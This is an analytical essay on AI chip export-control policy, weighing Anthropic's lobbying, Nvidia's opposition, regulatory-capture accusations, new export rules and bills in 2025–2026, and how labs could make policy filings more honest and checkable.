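### What did the position cost?

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using Claude, wherever they operated. It had already excluded customers in China. No law required the new ban, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when its annual revenue was running at about $5 billion. This is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up revenue because of its view of China. But one of its stated reasons was that such customers could use Claude's answers to train competing models, and a company interested only in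 profit might also give up a few percent of its revenue to prevent that.

Friction with Nvidia was a smaller risk for Anthropic than for most AI developers. Inter Capital, an investment site, describes about $145 billion of Anthropic's disclosed computing commitments, spread across Amazon's chips, Google's chips and data centres with Nvidia hardware. Nvidia could therefore make it harder for Anthropic to operate, but could not shut it down.

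Most of Anthropic's trouble with the Trump administration did not come from its support for chip controls. Olson traces the clash with the Pentagon, which blacklisted the company, to a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may be evidence of Anthropic's character, but it doesn't show that the company took a political risk by supporting chip controls. The April 2025 filing carried little such risk, because Washington had just restricted the H20 and Anthropic repeatedly credited the first Trump administration with starting the controls.

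Anthropic had more to lose from its position once the president changed course. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that in January 2026, as the administration prepared to allow more chip sales to China, Amodei said at Davos that this would be like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company that wanted favours from the White House would have kept quiet. Huang had personally and successfully lobbied Trump to lift the H20 restriction, according to Phenomenal World (2025). It is difficult to find a case where Nvidia gave up revenue for its position on export controls.

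### Do people with no stake agree?

Many people who sell neither chips nor AI models want to keep advanced chips out of China. Phenomenal World reports that when Trump lifted the H20 restriction, security experts and former officials from his first administration wrote to the commerce secretary calling the decision "a strategic misstep".

Sleepy disputes how independent such experts are. The column says that Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave nearly $100 million to a Georgetown University centre that studied chip controls, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House and then ran the research organisation RAND. He also joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, as one of its first trustees, but left within a few months. Tarun Chhabra, another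 alumnus of the centre, went from the National Security Council to run Anthropic's national security policy.

If these connections are as Sleepy describes them, several supporters of controls are less independent of each other than they seem, since they share funders and colleagues. But they don't all speak for Anthropic. Moskovitz might have funded both because he thought AI was dangerous, in which case the funding reflects a shared belief rather than an attempt to buy support. The network also doesn't explain why so many people outside it, including many in Congress, came to the same view.

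There are independent critics too. The physicist Tegmark argued that the entente strategy was "fundamentally flawed" and against America's own security interests. Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so build up the rival that Washington fears. His argument is close to Huang's, so Nvidia has some outside support too.

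There was much less agreement about the part of the rule that affected friendly countries. Brookings opposed it, and CSIS saw serious risks in it. Anthropic's support for the worldwide caps deserves more suspicion than its support for keeping chips from China, because the caps were expected to leave more of the scarce chips for American firms and had fewer defenders with no stake in the outcome.

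### When the controls fell on Anthropic

Anthropic also asked in its filing for export limits on "certain model weights", the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. These limits would regulate Anthropic's own industry but would burden Anthropic little, because it keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model. They would mainly affect companies that publish or ship their weights.

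Anthropic faced a harder test on 12 June 2026, when the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the order the first export control on specific AI models. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for every customer.

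Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable's safeguards, and that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order.

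Anthropic's compliance with a legal order is weak evidence that it acted responsibly, and its objections sound similar to Nvidia's, since both companies said that a control did far more harm than the evidence justified. But Anthropic also repeated, while an order under weaker rules was keeping its best products off the market, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

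That principle is compatible with Anthropic's support for the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published in full and opened to comment, whereas the June order came in a letter without details. But this falls short of proving good faith, because a large company can afford to satisfy a demanding regulator and smaller rivals may not be able to.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Huang and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to keep others out. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices. In October, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was mainly complaining about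 state AI laws, not chips. Amodei replied by listing Anthropic's agreements with the administration and pointing to the revenue the company had given up by refusing Chinese-controlled customers.

Mueller accuses the AI laboratories that urge tighter chip controls of "seeking protection from competition". This is economically plausible. A company that sells the best and most expensive models gains when makers of cheaper ones have less compute, and Olson observes that Amodei needs customers to believe Claude is worth its price. The argument doesn't require Amodei to be insincere, because someone who honestly fears Chinese AI can still overrate a policy that also makes his company richer.

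A more exact way to judge the charge is to ask whether a company's lobbying led to regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Anthropic's April filing on the Diffusion Rule doesn't meet the second condition, because the Biden administration wrote the rule before Anthropic commented and the Trump administration dropped it two weeks afterwards. Huang's lobbying over the H20 does meet it, because it changed a policy. Whether that was capture depends on whether selling the H20 was bad for the public. The American Conservative thinks it was, and accuses Nvidia of bending policy to benefit its shareholders at the nation's expense.

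Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that industry would get rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought companies did not yet have that goal because developers were not yet making money from AI. That reason no longer applies to Anthropic, which has $47 billion in annualised revenue. The paper also warns that companies sometimes make self-serving accusations of regulatory capture, and Nvidia's remark about manipulating regulators fits that description.

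The interviews add to the case against Anthropic by describing how companies can gain influence without changing anyone's mind. One expert said that companies can support people who already agree with them. Others described companies hiring former officials and donating to politicians. Sleepy's column alleges much the same about Anthropic, and the critics have a better case on this point than on the filing.

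### Political money and Huang's removal

American companies must report to Congress every quarter what they spend on lobbying. Anthropic reported $910,000 for April to June 2025, the period of the filing, up from $150,000 a year earlier. These totals cover all its lobbying, and the forms do not show how much it spent lobbying on chips.

They also leave out the larger sums. According to Sleepy, Anthropic twice gave $20 million in 2026 to a non-profit arm of Public First, a political group, and Amodei gave $1 million to its campaign committee. Anthropic's $40 million is more than forty times its lobbying bill for that quarter. A Republican branch of the group spent over $260,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who had co-sponsored a bill to freeze the chip controls on China for 30 months. He introduced it in December 2025, two days after Chhabra testified before his subcommittee. The sequence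 shows that Anthropic and Ricketts wanted the same thing. But the bill could not have been drafted and negotiated in two days in response to one hearing, and the campaign money came later.

Some critics go further and connect Anthropic with Huang's loss of his post in November 2026. He lost it after press reports that a businesswoman with whom he had had an affair was a Chinese spy, and he returned 11 days later. US intelligence agencies have not confirmed that she was a spy. In Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026), Branko Marcetic called the scandal "a huge boon" to China hawks and to other enormous AI firms, and listed ruthless anti-competitive behaviour among its causes and themes.

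Marcetic is right that Huang's rivals benefited, but that does not show they were responsible. By Marcetic's own account, the Washington Post traced the spy claim to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who had turned ambiguous CIA intelligence into a much firmer memo and circulated it from May. None of those steps required Anthropic's involvement. The timing of Anthropic's payments is not evidence of involvement either, because a company that lobbies every quarter will have made a payment shortly before any given event.

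### Nvidia's stake in Anthropic

In November 2025, six months after the "tall tales" remark, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia hardware.

Anthropic kept speaking out about chip exports after the deal, even though the deal might have given it a reason to stop. Chhabra asked Congress to keep the H200 out of China about two weeks later, and Amodei made his comparison with nuclear weapons the month after that. This is evidence that Anthropic's position was sincere, although the company risked less than it seems, because Nvidia wanted a big customer as much as Anthropic wanted chips.

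The deal means Nvidia now profits when Anthropic does. Press reports valued Anthropic at around $350 billion at the time, so $10 billion would have bought about 3 percent. At the 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth about $27 billion, before allowing for shares issued since. If export controls protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, they also protect Nvidia's investment. But Nvidia would make that gain only once, and it was selling $17 billion worth of products a year to China before the H20 restriction, so it still has much more to gain from open markets.

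## How should AI companies take part in chip policy?

Anthropic kept lobbying for chip controls after the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, but it no longer argued for caps on friendly countries. It concentrated on China and praised the Trump administration's plan to sell American AI to the rest of the world.

### Anthropic's later campaign

As Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025) made four requests to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He asked the US government to keep the H200 and similar chips out of China, whoever made them, to tighten controls on chipmaking machines, and to stop Chinese companies from using American chips and AI models remotely. He also asked for voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, agreed with allies.

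As part of the third request, Chhabra suggested that Congress consider restricting access to all frontier American models for companies headquartered in China. Anthropic had already barred these companies from using its own models, a decision he described as putting national security ahead of "our near-term profit interest". A law would also prevent Anthropic's American rivals from serving the customers it had turned away.

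Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper published in May, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the loopholes stay open, and the gap is only a few months. The loopholes include smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines. Anthropic also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better model.

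The paper's evidence is better than that in the 2025 filing. On smuggling, it cites the Super Micro indictment, whereas the filing cited GPUs packed with live lobsters. It also cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The main dispute in 2025 was whether Huawei could replace Nvidia abroad, and if the analysis is right, it cannot do so any time soon.

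The paper calls the controls "incredibly successful" but says the American lead is "at least several months". Anthropic attributes the small lead to the loopholes and distillation. That may be correct, but by this reasoning the size of the lead could never count against the controls, because a wide lead would mean they work and a narrow one would mean they need tightening. The forecast of 12 to 24 months is easier to test.

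### Three bills and a resignation

In September 2026, Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Anthropic supported three export-control bills that ITI had asked Congress to remove from the annual defence bill, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026).

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more power over chip sales to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a version that would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres.

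The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls with America's, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets and called 18 months "an eternity". That is a long time in the chip business, but the administration had already ruled out Blackwell sales to China by the time Chhabra testified, so the ban would mostly make that policy harder to reverse. The MATCH Act is riskier because it depends on allies whose companies would lose business. ASML, for example, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

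The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their advanced chips after export. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

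One way to track a chip is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia itself announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Nvidia's announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though smugglers may still find ways to defeat it.

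None of the three bills was law on 5 December 2026, but all were close. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of them, and the leaders of both houses had agreed to put them in the defence bill. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. Darrell West of Brookings thought Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wanted the military spending.

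Anthropic can take only some of the credit for this. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bills were already due to go into the Senate's defence package in July. The Huang scandal gave them new momentum. The businesswoman in the case had been an executive at Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 12 November, after Huang had stepped down, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of a "developing consensus" for limits.

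### From the H20 to the November rule

The administration had reversed its policy repeatedly. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction that summer. On 8 December, six days after Chhabra asked the Senate to keep the H200 out of China, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20. Faisal reports that Washington still allows sales case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip to China. These reversals are the best argument for putting the limits in a statute, because a president could not then drop them after meeting with a chief executive.

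Policy on foreign data centres, by contrast, became stricter. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals by controlling the export of the chips rather than the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

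BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $18 million at the prices in Anthropic's filing. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between linked buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's weak point is that it depends on what the supplier knows, and a front company can lie to its supplier about who will use the chips.

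The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale, according to Morrison Foerster. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This favours Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with compute.

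The rule does part of what Anthropic asked for in 2025. Like Anthropic's proposal, it targets high-risk countries and remote Chinese use of chips. But Anthropic wanted agreements between governments, while BIS requires exporters to get licences and sets no national caps. Without caps, Anthropic's request to lower the no-licence threshold no longer has a purpose. Its third request, for more money and better monitoring at BIS, depends partly on Congress, and the new rule gives BIS more applications and reports to handle. BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which Anthropic had supported.

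There is no sign that Anthropic influenced the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The statement does not mention Anthropic.

### Should a lab lobby at all?

Anthropic believes AI labs should argue openly for the policies they think are right. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". The best argument for this view is that labs learn before anyone else how more compute affects a model, and if they keep quiet, officials will hear mostly from companies that sell chips. Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier chip bill. The main drawback of open advocacy is that people discount what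 a company says when it has a stake in the outcome, even if it is true.

A lab could instead supply technical facts and leave the choice of policy to the government, though none of the companies in this dispute limits itself to that. Outsiders can check facts more easily than forecasts, and officials can use them without adopting the company's aims. But the company still chooses which facts to give, and to whom. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia gave him the fact Congress needed about chip tracking, but only in private, while its trade association was telling Congress that tracking might be impossible.

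Others would prefer independent bodies to make the case. Wei and colleagues come close to this view in their study of regulatory capture, recommending more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for work on AI. Such bodies have no sales to protect, so their support counts for more. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged House leaders to pass the chip bills. But independent work is often slow and short of data. Epoch published its smuggling estimate in 2026, long after the government had dropped the Diffusion Rule, and had to guess at much that Nvidia's sales records might have shown.

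Open advocacy seems the best of these options, mainly because companies would still try to influence policy under the alternatives, but less visibly. A lab that lobbies openly should still make its claims easy to check, and Anthropic did this for some claims in the 2025 filing but not for others.

### Redrafting the 2025 filing

Anthropic published its full submission, as every company should, and this let Combs check its footnotes. The blog post was less careful, because it gave the tenfold training cost without its conditions. A better version would be: "By 2027, a country that had nothing better than 2020 chips could pay up to ten times as much to train a model, if the controls worked perfectly." Before a summary is published, a policy employee should check that every number keeps its conditions from the original study, and could ask the study's author to read the sentence.

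Anthropic should also have stated in the filing what it would gain. It praised the caps for keeping data centres "in America and by American firms". It could have added: "Anthropic is one of those firms. We are short of chips and would probably get more of them under this rule, and we would face weaker Chinese competition. The rule would also limit how much our suppliers can build abroad." This would have done Anthropic little harm, since Nvidia accused it of self-interest anyway, and officials could have taken that interest into account when judging the caps. The employee should write this disclosure first, because it shows which of the company's claims most need outside evidence.

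Evidence should match the claim it supports. The filing misreported the Singapore case. Based on what was known at the time, it could have read: "Prosecutors in Singapore say three men lied to Dell and Super Micro about where servers would end up, in transactions worth $390 million. The servers went to Malaysia and may contain Nvidia chips. Press reports, not prosecutors, link them to DeepSeek." That version is less dramatic but harder to mock. To write it, the employee needed only to open each source and note who made the allegation and which product it concerned. The same check would have led the employee to cut the fake belly example.

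The 2026 paper has a similar fault. Anthropic lists Chinese use of foreign data centres under "illicit and evasive compute access". It was fair to call this use evasive, but not illicit, because the controls of the time did not cover it, as Anthropic says in the same passage.

When a company finds a mistake, it should correct it in the document itself. Anthropic stood by its filing after Nvidia attacked it, but it could have added a dated note: "The 53,000 chips in the South Korean case were communications chips, not AI chips. We have withdrawn the case as evidence about AI." This would have left the argument about shell companies intact and removed the claim that Nvidia could most easily attack. The employee should agree before publication on who will handle corrections, because few people will want to volunteer during a public dispute.

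A company should also support rules that bind it as well as others. Anthropic's filing asked for limits on exporting model weights, which were an easy test for the company. Anthropic also wanted some foreign governments to stop remote Chinese use of their data centres. The equivalent for Anthropic was to stop selling Claude to Chinese-owned companies abroad, which it did just over four months later. The filing would have been more convincing if Anthropic had written in it, "We will apply the same restriction to our own customers from September, whether or not the government requires it." For each burden that the filing would put on someone else, the employee should look for the nearest equivalent in the company's own business.

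Independent checks are hardest to arrange. Anthropic argued that smugglers could exploit the exemption for orders under 1,700 H100s by placing several orders just below that limit. This was plausible, but the exemption had not yet come into use, so nobody could know how often this would happen. Researchers could have examined the size of the orders in known smuggling cases. If most were far larger than 1,700 chips and smugglers had no easy way to split them, a lower threshold would have burdened honest buyers and done little to stop smuggling.

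Anthropic could have paid for such a study, but readers might reasonably distrust research that a company funds to test its own claims. It would be better for Anthropic and Nvidia to share the cost, let a third party choose the researchers and promise to publish whatever they find. Before the results arrive, the employee should write down which finding would lead the company to withdraw its request.
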